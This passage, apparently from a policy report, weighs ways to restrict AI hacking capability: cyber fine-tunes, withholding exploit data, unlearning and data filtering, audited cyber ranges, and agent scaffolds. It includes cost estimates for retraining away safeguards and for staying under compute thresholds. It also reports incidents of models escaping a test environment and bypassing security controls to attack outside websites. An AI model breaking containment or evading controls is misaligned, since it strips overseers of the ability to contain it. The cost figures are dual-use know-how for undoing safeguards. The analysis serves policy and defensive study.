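In the comparison Zhuo and colleagues published in August 2025, the best fine-tuned Qwen3 model scored 33.4%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model released six months earlier, scored 39.0%. A year later, OpenAegis beat two larger open-weight models, Kimi K2.7 by 6.4 points and GLM-5.2 by 14.8. But Claude Opus 4.6, released six months before those results, had already scored 67% on the same test in Anthropic's trials, though under different conditions. Fine-tuning seems to move an open-weight model only part of the way towards the best closed models.

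A ban would then cause a delay, probably a short one. AISI found that recent open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, general open-weight models would soon reach OpenAegis's level. The delay could still give defenders time to install patches.

But the next model can be fine-tuned too. If each new open-weight model gains another 10 or 20 points from specialised training, a specialised version will always be ahead of the general one, and a ban would keep having an effect. The gpt-oss result suggests that the gains shrink as general agent training improves, and the OpenAegis result suggests that they don't, but two studies with such different designs aren't enough to settle the question.

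Developers are also starting to include specialised cyber training in general-purpose models. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a general open-weight model trained with reinforcement learning to trigger vulnerabilities, using tens of thousands of confirmed flaws from the public project OSS-Fuzz. Because a complex program can crash in dozens of ways, the scoring program rewarded the model only when both the type of flaw and the location of the crash matched the intended vulnerability. *MiMo-V2.6* describes triggering vulnerabilities as a basic offensive skill that underlies exploit development.

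When a general model overtakes an older specialist, it may be because it practised the same cyber exercises. A ban that covered only separate cyber fine-tunes would give developers a reason to move these exercises into general training, where the skill would reach every user of the model instead of a few security teams. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict the exercises themselves.

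### What defenders would lose

Companies already sell and share models fine-tuned for security. Cisco publishes Foundation-Sec, an open-weight model that it trained further on security material. OpenAI and Google offer cyber variants of their own models, with checks on who may use them.

Some of this work gives attackers very little help. The models in *Minerva* match threat reports to known attack techniques, types of software weakness and recommended countermeasures. Analysts need these labels to decide what to fix first. A ban on all security fine-tunes would take such models away from analysts and probably wouldn't stop intrusions.

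Small organisations would lose more than large ones. A hospital that can't send its code or incident records to an outside company may need a model small enough to run on its own machines. The *CyberForge* results suggest that specialised training can make such a model about as good at repairs as one more than twice its size. Zhuo and colleagues also found that their fine-tuned model came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at a much lower cost per task.

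Fine-tunes that raise offensive skill are harder to judge. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* proposes that defenders train offensive agents, keep them inside audited cyber ranges, and pass on what they learn to agents that can only defend. A complete ban on such fine-tunes would prevent this, but an exemption for audited ranges would allow it. Limiting the final agents to defence may still be difficult, because an agent that finds a flaw in order to repair it has already done part of an attacker's work, as the photo-upload example showed.

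### Defining a restricted fine-tune by purpose

The training rarely shows what a fine-tune is for, so it is hard to spare defenders by restricting only fine-tunes made for attack. Zhuo and colleagues trained their models to break into systems and say they did so to help people find and repair flaws, but an attacker who copied their method could say the same. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the techniques to attack.

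A purpose rule would also miss skills that nobody intended to use for harm. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning for ordinary security work can produce a dangerous capability as a by-product. According to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight AI, well-meaning users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, including refusals, when they fine-tune it for something else, and standard tests often fail to detect this. A rule that required bad intent would exempt these users, but a rule that didn't would penalise people who had no idea what they had done.

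A rule based on purpose would work best against sellers, because advertising a model for breaking into other people's networks is evidence of its purpose. It would do little about people who don't reveal what their models are for.

### By computing power

Computing power is easier to define than intent, and regulators already use it to identify large models. But it is a poor guide to fine-tunes. Wei and colleagues worked with a budget of eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. At a realistic speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this comes to:

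8 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

US lawmakers have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to pick out the largest models. That is more than eight million times as much.

Zhuo and colleagues' training runs were also small. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters and was trained in two passes over 9,464 recordings of at most 32,768 tokens each. This gives an upper limit of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 80 H100-hours, which would cost less than $400 at the price Wei and colleagues used. The same calculation for the 486 verified recordings gives about four H100-hours and less than $20. These estimates exclude the cost of making the recordings and of failed experiments, but an attacker who obtained the recordings from someone else would avoid most of that cost.

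The EU rule that Riegler and colleagues describe doesn't cover these runs either, because its threshold is about a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, almost 300,000 times the eight-hour budget. Even the well-funded attacker that OpenAI imagined could stay below the threshold. At the same hourly price, a million dollars would buy about 220,000 H100-hours, or 3.2 × 10²³ operations, which is around a tenth of the threshold.

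A government could set a much lower threshold, but it would then cover people fine-tuning models for translation or customer service, because the amount of compute doesn't indicate what a model is being trained to do. California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would instead have placed models fine-tuned *within* a set compute limit under the same framework as the original model, as Wei and colleagues explain. This would have covered low-compute fine-tunes of the largest models, but it wouldn't have distinguished fine-tuning for hacking from any other kind.

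### By measured gain

Under a third definition, which is closer to the actual concern, a regulator could test a model before and after fine-tuning and restrict it if its hacking score rose by more than a set amount. This would leave most threat-intelligence models unrestricted but restrict OpenAegis, whatever its makers intended.

The tests would have to be large, because a rule that relied on a small test could restrict one fine-tune and permit another purely by chance. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, the *Cyber-Zero* training raised Qwen3-32B's score from 5.0% to 17.5%, or from two puzzles to seven. If the two runs count as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on that 12.5-point gain is about 14 points. Across all 323 puzzles, the gain is 11.4 points and the margin is about seven, so the gain is convincing.

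The regulator would also have to choose what to compare the model with. OpenAegis scores 28.5 points higher than its base model, but only 6.4 points higher than Kimi K2.7, which anyone could use instead. The second comparison is more relevant for estimating harm. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks follows this principle. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time and under similar conditions. If a law treated fine-tunes in the same way, a model restricted in August could be legal by December just because better general models had come out.

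That flexibility carries a risk that Wallace and colleagues raise about open-weight releases. If each release is allowed as long as it is only slightly better than the last, a series of them can reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a big step. A rule that limits gain would therefore also need an absolute limit.

Nobody can measure the gain until training is over, so this definition suits a rule about releasing or selling fine-tunes better than a rule about making them. CFG proposes something similar for open-weight models in general, with wider release for models that developers have shown to be safe. The testing would have to come before publication. Companies such as Cisco and platforms that host fine-tunes for others could reasonably submit models for testing, but someone who spends $20 on a fine-tune and keeps it private would have no reason to.

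## Removal experiments: withholding exploit data and training environments

Someone who fine-tunes a model in private still needs something to train it on. A government could therefore restrict developers' access to exploit data and training environments. Such material improved hacking scores in most of the fine-tuning studies, so a model never trained on it should be worse at hacking. Researchers have tested this idea on small models, and in 2026 several companies tried it on models they released.

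### What a rule could withhold

The most obvious material to withhold is public attack code, which includes archives of exploits for known flaws and proof-of-concept code, which may show only that a flaw exists. A withholding rule could also cover write-ups of capture-the-flag challenges, recorded agent runs, vulnerability benchmarks and offensive training environments.

| Material | How much is public | What it takes to make more |
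|---|---|---|
| Exploit archives and proof-of-concept code | A great deal, for flaws already disclosed | Days or weeks of expert work for a sophisticated exploit |
| Challenge write-ups | Thousands | Very little, since players write them anyway |
| Recorded agent runs | Some research collections | Computing time on a capable model |
| Vulnerability benchmarks | Many | Expert time to choose flaws and check the scoring |
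| Environments for single flaws or puzzles | Many, because a benchmark can serve as one | Weeks for a small research team |
| Realistic cyber ranges | Few | Copies of whole networks, with isolation and monitoring |

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* notes that public databases list vulnerabilities, but that more realistic material, such as records of complex attacks on real systems, is hard to obtain, partly because releasing it raises ethical problems. Labelling these records also takes a lot of expertise.

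Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that an exploit for a valuable target can take years to develop, but much less skilled people can use it once somebody packages it into a standard attack tool. A rule on exploit data would therefore do the most good before then, while only the exploit's author has it.

Simple training environments are easy to build because public bug records supply enormous numbers of flawed programs. University researchers built ExploitGym and ExploitBench in only weeks. A range that imitates a company's whole network is much harder to build, and few organisations have one.

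### Filtering, unlearning and confinement

Before training a model, a developer can filter documents on a dangerous subject out of the data. This is thorough, but if the developer later finds that the filter missed something, they may have to retrain the model from scratch.

Unlearning trains a finished model further until it performs badly on the chosen subject. This costs far less than training a new model without the relevant data, but the knowledge may remain in the model, and a little retraining could bring it back.

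A developer can also use a technique called gradient routing to confine the knowledge to a removable part of the model. The developer reserves some of the model's parameters for the dangerous subject, and documents on that subject can change only those parameters. Before a public release, the developer deletes those parameters. A single training run produces a restricted model for everyone and a full one for vetted users, which would suit trusted access. But someone still has to decide which documents count as dangerous, and deleting the reserved parameters achieves little if the rest of the model has learned the same skill from ordinary code.

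### An early attempt to unlearn hacking

In 2024, Li and colleagues tried to make models unlearn cyber knowledge. They spent more than $200,000 on a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The security questions cover gathering information about a target, finding flaws and building exploits, delivering the attack, and keeping control of the machine.

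Their unlearning method, CUT, works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. The researchers gave the model the sentence "You are a novice at penetration testing" and subtracted the activations for the same sentence with "an expert" in place of "a novice". The difference, *h*, points roughly from expertise towards ignorance. They then retrained the model to reduce this total:

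forget loss = average of ‖new(x) − (old(x) + c·h)‖², over texts about hacking

retain loss = average of ‖new(x) − old(x)‖², over ordinary texts

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here *old* and *new* are the activations of the original and retrained models, *c* sets how far to push the model towards ignorance, and *α* sets the weight given to preserving everything else. The hacking texts came from a crawl of GitHub, and the ordinary texts came from Wikipedia.

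The table compares CUT with three older methods. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Model | Unlearning method | Cyber questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Yi-34B | None | 45.8% | 72.9% |
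| Yi-34B | CUT | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The smaller model's answers became no better than guesses, and it lost little general knowledge. But the averages don't show the damage close to the target. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college computer science but lost most of its knowledge of introductory computer security. Neither test measures how well a model writes programs, so the results don't show how much CUT harmed coding ability.

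Li and colleagues accept that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as security professionals.

The researchers also checked whether the knowledge was still hidden in the model. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would extract a forbidden answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but failed on the unlearned version after 2,500. The search used only one question from each subject. Its failure is encouraging for a model that stays on a company's servers, but someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it instead of searching for a prompt.

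### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers can consistently undo existing protections on open-weight models within several hundred steps of retraining, each a single update to the model's parameters. The researchers therefore tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data from the start, using biology as their test case.

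The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To filter the training data, they used a list of suspicious terms that a larger model had produced from 24,453 biology papers. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, which determined whether the document was removed. Fewer than 10% of documents reached the classifier, so it used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data.

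The filtered models did badly on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the missing material when the researchers retrained them on up to 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training.

That is a big improvement on earlier methods, but the attack was still cheap. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, it comes to:

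6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about the same as the budget Wei and colleagues used, which was eight hours on a single H100, or roughly $40. Material for retraining a model to hack exists in similar quantities. The simulated recordings Zhuo and colleagues made for *Cyber-Zero* contain at most 310 million tokens.

Filtering can also be bypassed without retraining the model. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues partly prevented this with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then gave it the missing information.

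### Why hacking may be harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues say their method can be applied to other subjects. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* disagrees in the case of cyber, arguing that many attacks don't depend on remembered exploits because a model can reason about how a system works, infer where it is weak, and construct an attack.

The photo service shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has no exploits in its training data but is good at analyzing ordinary code. It can detect that a function uses the size stated in a picture file without checking it, and it can predict from normal programming what happens when a program writes past the end of its memory. It can then make a picture with a false size and try it. If nothing happens, it can change the file and try again a few seconds later. Testing an idea about a virus, by contrast, requires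 a laboratory and may take weeks.

The gap that O'Brien and colleagues found is also wider for hacking, because a hacking agent can usually see the most important information, which is the target's code or responses. If it can search the web, it can also look up the flaw.

It is also hard to identify what to remove. In biology, a word list can separate most documents about dangerous pathogens from those on unrelated subjects. In programming, "payload" often just means the data in a message, and "injection" is a standard way to connect parts of a program. A list of attack terms would catch a lot of harmless code, along with the bug reports, patches, and tests for old flaws from which a model learns to write safe software. A classifier could keep some of these documents, but a good description of a flaw is useful for both fixing and exploiting it.

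Filtering can still be useful, but it is more likely to limit advanced exploit writing than flaw finding. Getting past a modern browser's defences takes specialised tricks that are much less obvious than a missing size check. A model might eventually rediscover these tricks, but having read about them or practised them surely helps. Advanced exploit writing is also where Claude Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 after Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks.

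### Anthropic's attempt with Opus 4.7

Before Opus 5, Anthropic had tried to reduce a model's cyber skill directly. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. Anthropic didn't describe the method in the announcement, but it said Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

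On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8%. Coding improved while this score barely changed, as expected from a selective reduction in hacking ability. But Opus 4.7 could still trigger almost three-quarters of the flaws.

There is little evidence that Anthropic's efforts caused even this small drop. Opus 4.7 also fell from 83.7% to 79.3% on a web-search test, a bigger drop in a skill that Anthropic had not said it wanted to reduce. The CyberGym scores also depend on the test conditions. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had reported 67% for Opus 4.6, presumably using a different set-up. The resulting change in Opus 4.6's score was about ten times the difference between the two models. A fair test would compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained in the same way but without the efforts to reduce its cyber capability.

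### Moonshot's comparison

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published nearly that comparison in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from both the training data and the reinforcement learning environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model it planned to release with open weights. On an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

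This is the most direct evidence so far on removing cyber material from a leading model, and the effect is modest. The share of failed tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But an attacker with a private copy can try again, and if a second attempt succeeded on half of the failed tasks, the score would return to 90.5%. However, the test may have been too easy to show a larger gap in advanced exploit writing, because both versions did so well.

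The filtered model also outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3. At least on Moonshot's own test, one generation of general progress therefore added more capability than the removal took away. According to The Indian Express, nobody has independently verified these results.

Moonshot removed data and environments together, so its result doesn't show which mattered more. Training two more versions, one without the data and one without the environments, would show this. Once outsiders have the weights, they could also retrain K3.1 Pro on public recordings of attacks and measure how quickly it returns to 90.5%. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens would in theory take about 130 H100-hours and cost less than $600. The real cost would be higher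 because such a large model needs many processors to hold it, but a criminal group could probably afford it.

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found cyber material and vulnerability-research tasks had already slipped into its reinforcement learning environments and its mid-training data, the selected material used late in a model's initial training. So a developer can give a model practice at hacking without planning to. The same may have happened with Mythos Preview. A ban on offensive training would also have to make developers search their ordinary coding exercises for such tasks.

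### What outside tests of Kimi K3 add

The independent tests were of Kimi K3, which came before the filtering. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that American and British government evaluators found it far behind the leading cyber models at writing exploits. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it averaged 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Irregular, a security company, was more impressed by the model's performance on smaller technical tasks, including browser exploitation and memory corruption.

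K3 did much better on general tests than on these exploit tests. The Decoder suggests that this gap may be the result of an accidental removal experiment. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain a lot of good programming and very little exploit writing. If K3 was trained on them, the lack of exploit examples noticeably lowered its exploit scores. But the accusation is unproven, and K3 may have had less practice at long attacks for some other reason.

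### Where Tencent drew the line

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November 2026. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista, Reuters) reports that the company kept training material on identifying and fixing flaws but excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems, exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing.

This line roughly follows the evidence, because it leaves alone the skill that is hardest to separate from coding and targets the one that seems easier to limit. But it has drawbacks for defenders. Analysts rely on reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code, to understand malicious software. Small organisations that can't afford human penetration testers would also lose an open model that could do the work.

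Tencent said its own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed higher risks in helping users break into software. That result would be easier to interpret if Tencent also gave a score for an unfiltered Hy4, as Moonshot did for Kimi. Sunil and Baptista write that Tencent planned to release the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

Other Chinese developers chose different measures, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. Before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.AI reviewed the model and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, which let them start repairs early without making the model any worse. At the time, China's government was proposing to restrict exports of some AI hacking tools. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive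 material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk, and Moonshot's figures support both points.

### Training attackers only in audited ranges

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* proposes that defenders train offensive agents under strict control, which is almost the reverse of removal. It argues that an attacker with a cheap agent can try thousands of small or neglected targets and profit from only a few successes, so the agent doesn't have to be an expert.

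Under the proposal, an organisation would test each saved version of an offensive agent on standard measures of hacking skill, then use the results to decide where that version could run and who could use it. The agent would attack faithful copies of real systems inside an audited cyber range, with no access to the public internet and only the tools it needed. Tamper-evident logs would record every tool call and failure. The organisation would then turn the agent's discoveries into patches, tests and training material for separate defensive agents, and only those defensive agents would leave the range.

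This would let defenders study exploits on realistic systems, which the public puzzles don't offer. But the range has to contain an agent trained entirely to get past barriers. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI got past security controls and attacked outside websites in the summer of 2026. An institution with an audit certificate could also fail to contain its agent.

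The proposal also relies on restricting access to an offensive agent, even though one of its reasons for dismissing access controls is that restricted models can leak or be replicated. Such an agent would be an especially attractive target for theft.

Even so, a range is a better place for this training than an ordinary development cluster. Developers already need offensive environments to test their models. Anthropic, for example, started its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag puzzles and has added harder benchmarks as its models improved. Rules on isolation and logging could cover these tests and any training that uses the same equipment.

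### Data and environments as subjects for a treaty

A treaty banning exploit data would not be worth making. Thousands of copies of the public material already exist, and nobody can withdraw them. New material appears whenever somebody fixes a flaw and explains the fix, so a strict ban would interfere with the disclosures defenders use to learn what to patch. The most important exploits are unpublished, and governments that hold them have strong reasons not to declare them.

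States could more plausibly agree on what training data goes into models for open release. Developers could leave out material on writing exploits and publish a comparison with an unfiltered version, as Moonshot did. Nobody would have to delete an archive, and the agreement would bind a small number of large companies, some of which already filter voluntarily. The benefit would probably be modest, since K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, and temporary, since anyone with the weights can train the model on some of the missing material.

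Offensive training environments are a somewhat better candidate for a ban. Judging by Opus 5, removing them seems more likely to limit exploit writing, although Moonshot's combined experiment can't confirm this. Realistic ranges are also expensive, and relatively few organisations run them. But governments are among those organisations, so a ban would require states to close the ranges where they train their own forces and test their own defences. A laboratory could also still build simple environments from publicly known flaws within weeks.

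A rule on how cyber ranges are used would be easier to accept than a ban on them. States could keep their ranges and let companies run licensed ones, provided that any model rewarded for breaking into systems stayed inside the range or went only to vetted defenders. Evaluators could keep their tests, because the rule would apply to the model's training and release. Inspectors would need to see developers' training records, since test scores alone wouldn't show whether a developer had broken the rule.

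## Scaffold experiments: what the software around a model adds

Building a scaffold involves no training, so it leaves no training records for inspectors to check. The scaffold can still change what a model achieves, because it determines which tools the model can use, how long it can keep working, and whether anything catches its mistakes. Before restricting offensive scaffolds, a government would want to know how much they add to a model's hacking ability and whether a rule could distinguish them from the scaffolds programmers use every day.

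### What a scaffold contains

Suppose a company wants an agent to search its photo-upload service for flaws. The agent needs a planning loop, the cycle of commands and results found in every scaffold. It also needs memory, because a long search produces much more text than a model can read at once. Some scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Others start a fresh agent and give it notes on the work so far. Anthropic needed fresh starts in a scaffold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because compaction alone wasn't enough for the model to do well on long tasks.

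Tool connections let the model act. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three coding scaffolds that provide very different tools. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add long instructions, automatic compaction, and tools for searching and editing files. A security scaffold may also connect the model to a scanner, or to a program that sends the photo service thousands of malformed pictures.

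Larger scaffolds divide the work among several agents. According to Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a single agent can run out of room for a target's output, lose track of its earlier analysis, and be slowed by doing only one thing at a time. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes HPTSA, a system in which a planning agent creates sub-agents for particular classes of flaw. HPTSA outperformed single agents. ARTEMIS, another multi-agent system in the survey, outperformed most human professionals in a study on a live company network.

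A scaffold can also check results. It might run the service to confirm that a picture crashes it, or have another model review the claim. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that has published a guide to building such systems, recommends using one model to find flaws and another to validate them, because a single model tends to analyze code the same way every time.

| Part | In an ordinary coding agent | In an offensive scaffold |
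|---|---|---|
| Planning loop | Makes an edit, reads the result, tries again | The same loop with a different goal |
| Memory | Keeps track of a long repair | Keeps track of a long attack |
| Tool connections | Command line, file search, editor | The same, often with scanners or attack tools |
| Division of work | A coordinator and several code reviewers | A coordinator and specialists in different flaws |
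| Checking of results | Do the tests pass? | Did the program crash, or did the break-in succeed? |

Most of these parts are the same in both columns, and builders reuse them. Cloudflare uses one coordinator-and-reviewers design for both ordinary code review and vulnerability discovery, according to sysdesign-wiki, a third-party summary of its engineering posts. The blogger ndurner describes CodeCome, a small vulnerability-finding scaffold that Pablo Ruiz built on OpenCode. A rule that covered planning loops or memory would therefore cover nearly every coding agent. To avoid that, the rule would have to target the few attack-specific pieces, such as a collection of prepared exploits or a check that confirms a break-in, but penetration testers use those too.

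### A tiny model in an elaborate scaffold

Riegler and colleagues measured how much a scaffold can add to a very weak model. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type. The model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, has 1.2 billion parameters and runs on a consumer laptop.

In the full pipeline, seven copies of the model with different roles examined the source code, while pattern-matching rules flagged suspicious lines. The pipeline then ran the program on handmade inputs and on variations the model wrote, using a standard tool to report memory errors. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

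The researchers then switched off the handmade inputs, the pattern rules, and a step that tidied up the labels on findings. The model had to write its own test inputs, some of which were just placeholder text, and none of them triggered a planted flaw. It did cite six lines of code as suspicious, and two of those contained planted flaws. Measured by verified crashes, the same model's score on the same program fell from nine out of nine to zero, or to two if correctly cited lines are counted instead.

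The model contributed little to the nine finds. Running the program on prepared inputs exposed seven flaws, and targeted searches of the source code found the other two. The only find credited to the model was a password written into the code, which a search had already found. Almost all of the scaffold's effectiveness came from conventional software testing, so banning the parts responsible would mean banning tools that programmers use to test their own code.

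The result applies narrowly, and Riegler and colleagues state most of its limits themselves. They had tuned the pipeline against these nine flaws over five versions, and one early version got a perfect score only because it read the names of the flaws in the program's comments. They accept that finding all nine does not show how the pipeline would perform on other software, but argue that tuning did not create the gap, since no amount of it would help the model with the handmade parts turned off. They are only partly right, because tuning raised the higher of the two scores and so widened the gap. The full pipeline would probably find fewer flaws in an unfamiliar program.

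They also tested only one size of model, and make no claim that scaffolds matter more than models.

### Comparisons with stronger models

AgentFlow, a system built by Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), searches for a scaffold automatically. A program proposes a change to the scaffold, runs it, reads the records of what the agents did and which code they reached, and then proposes another change. Riegler and colleagues report that an open-weight model in this search loop found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical ones that allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox. Measuring how much the scaffold contributed would require running the same model with a plain scaffold and equal computing power.

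The AgentFlow study also reports that, with the model held fixed, pass rates on 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. These were general command-line tasks, not attacks, so the result shows that scaffolds matter for agent work in general.

Other lists for the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, show a narrower range. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (qepo17, 2026) reports scores with Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code to 81.8% for the ForgeCode scaffold. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17* lists AgentFlow first, at 84.3%. The fourfold range presumably includes much weaker entries further down the rankings.

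Even 24 points would be a big effect, but Liu and Han give reasons to be careful with such gaps. Most published comparisons run each combination once, although ten runs of one unchanged setup on a software-repair test have differed by up to six points. The connection between a scaffold and a test also affects the score. In one study they cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Builders who compete on a public ranking may also tune their scaffolds to its tasks, as Riegler and colleagues did with their nine flaws.

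Liu and Han therefore tested seven models on repairing real software without internet access. They ran the models in three scaffolds, each used as its maker ships it, and repeated runs with nothing changed. No scaffold was consistently best. On the larger set of tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

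There were exceptions. OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two scaffolds with one Qwen model, partly, it seems, because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A regulator who tested a scaffold with one model could therefore misjudge its effect on another.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared each model's associated scaffold with Inspect, a general-purpose one, on 570 investigation tasks. It found a clear difference in success for GLM and DeepSeek, but not for Claude, GPT or Qwen. Qwen's averages were similar, but it succeeded on 75 cases only in its own scaffold and on 59 only in Inspect. An attacker who can try both would succeed more often than either average suggests, though Liu and Han's reruns suggest that running the same scaffold twice might work almost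 as well.

The two bodies of evidence are reasonably consistent. A bad scaffold, or one badly connected to its task, can severely limit a capable model, while competent scaffolds often perform similarly. But the best evidence for small differences comes from coding, and a long attack on a network may depend more on memory and division of work than a software repair does.

### Longer runs

An attacker can also get more from a model by letting it work for longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated networks at different token budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the company network, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special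 technical skill from the operator.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular report that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each:

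success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(tokens / 2 million)

On this curve, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. Returns diminish quickly, but an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60. If 30% of such attempts succeed, each success costs about $33.

Part of a model's ability to use a large budget comes from the scaffold. AISI used compaction to help models keep track of long attempts, and it says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, so the ability seems to come mostly from the model. The Decoder reports that AISI also found that extra computing helps most where an agent can verify its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and barely helps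 where feedback is missing or late.

Restricting specialised scaffolds would leave this route open, because compaction is a standard feature of coding agents and anyone can raise a spending limit.

### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

If better models do more of the planning and checking themselves, a rule on scaffolds will lose value with each release. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark study, Harness-Bench, which found that weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) gives an example from website tasks, comparing a plain loop that calls tools with a scaffold that had gradually turned recurring steps into reusable code.

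| Model | Scaffolds compared | Task | Lowest score | Highest score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Plain loop; learned scaffold | Websites | 6.7% | About 45% | *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* |
| gpt-oss-120b | Plain loop; learned scaffold | Websites | 30.0% | About 45% | *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Six ranked scaffolds | Command line | 58.0% | 81.8% | qepo17 |
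| Claude Opus 5.5 | Three coding scaffolds | 45 hard software repairs | 80% | 84% | Liu and Han |

The learned scaffold raised the smallest model's score by about 38 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 15, which left gpt-oss-120b no better than the smallest model. Opus 5.5 did about as well with only a command line, repairing 37 of the 45 hardest programs, as it did in Claude Code (36 or 37) and OpenCode (38). Mythos Preview also seems to need little scaffolding to find and exploit flaws, since Anthropic's set-up was a standard coding assistant with one paragraph of instructions.

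The pattern has exceptions. The weakest model in Liu and Han's study did slightly better with the bare command line than with either full product. Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, still gained a lot from the best scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. The rows of the table also come from different tests, so they can't establish a trend.

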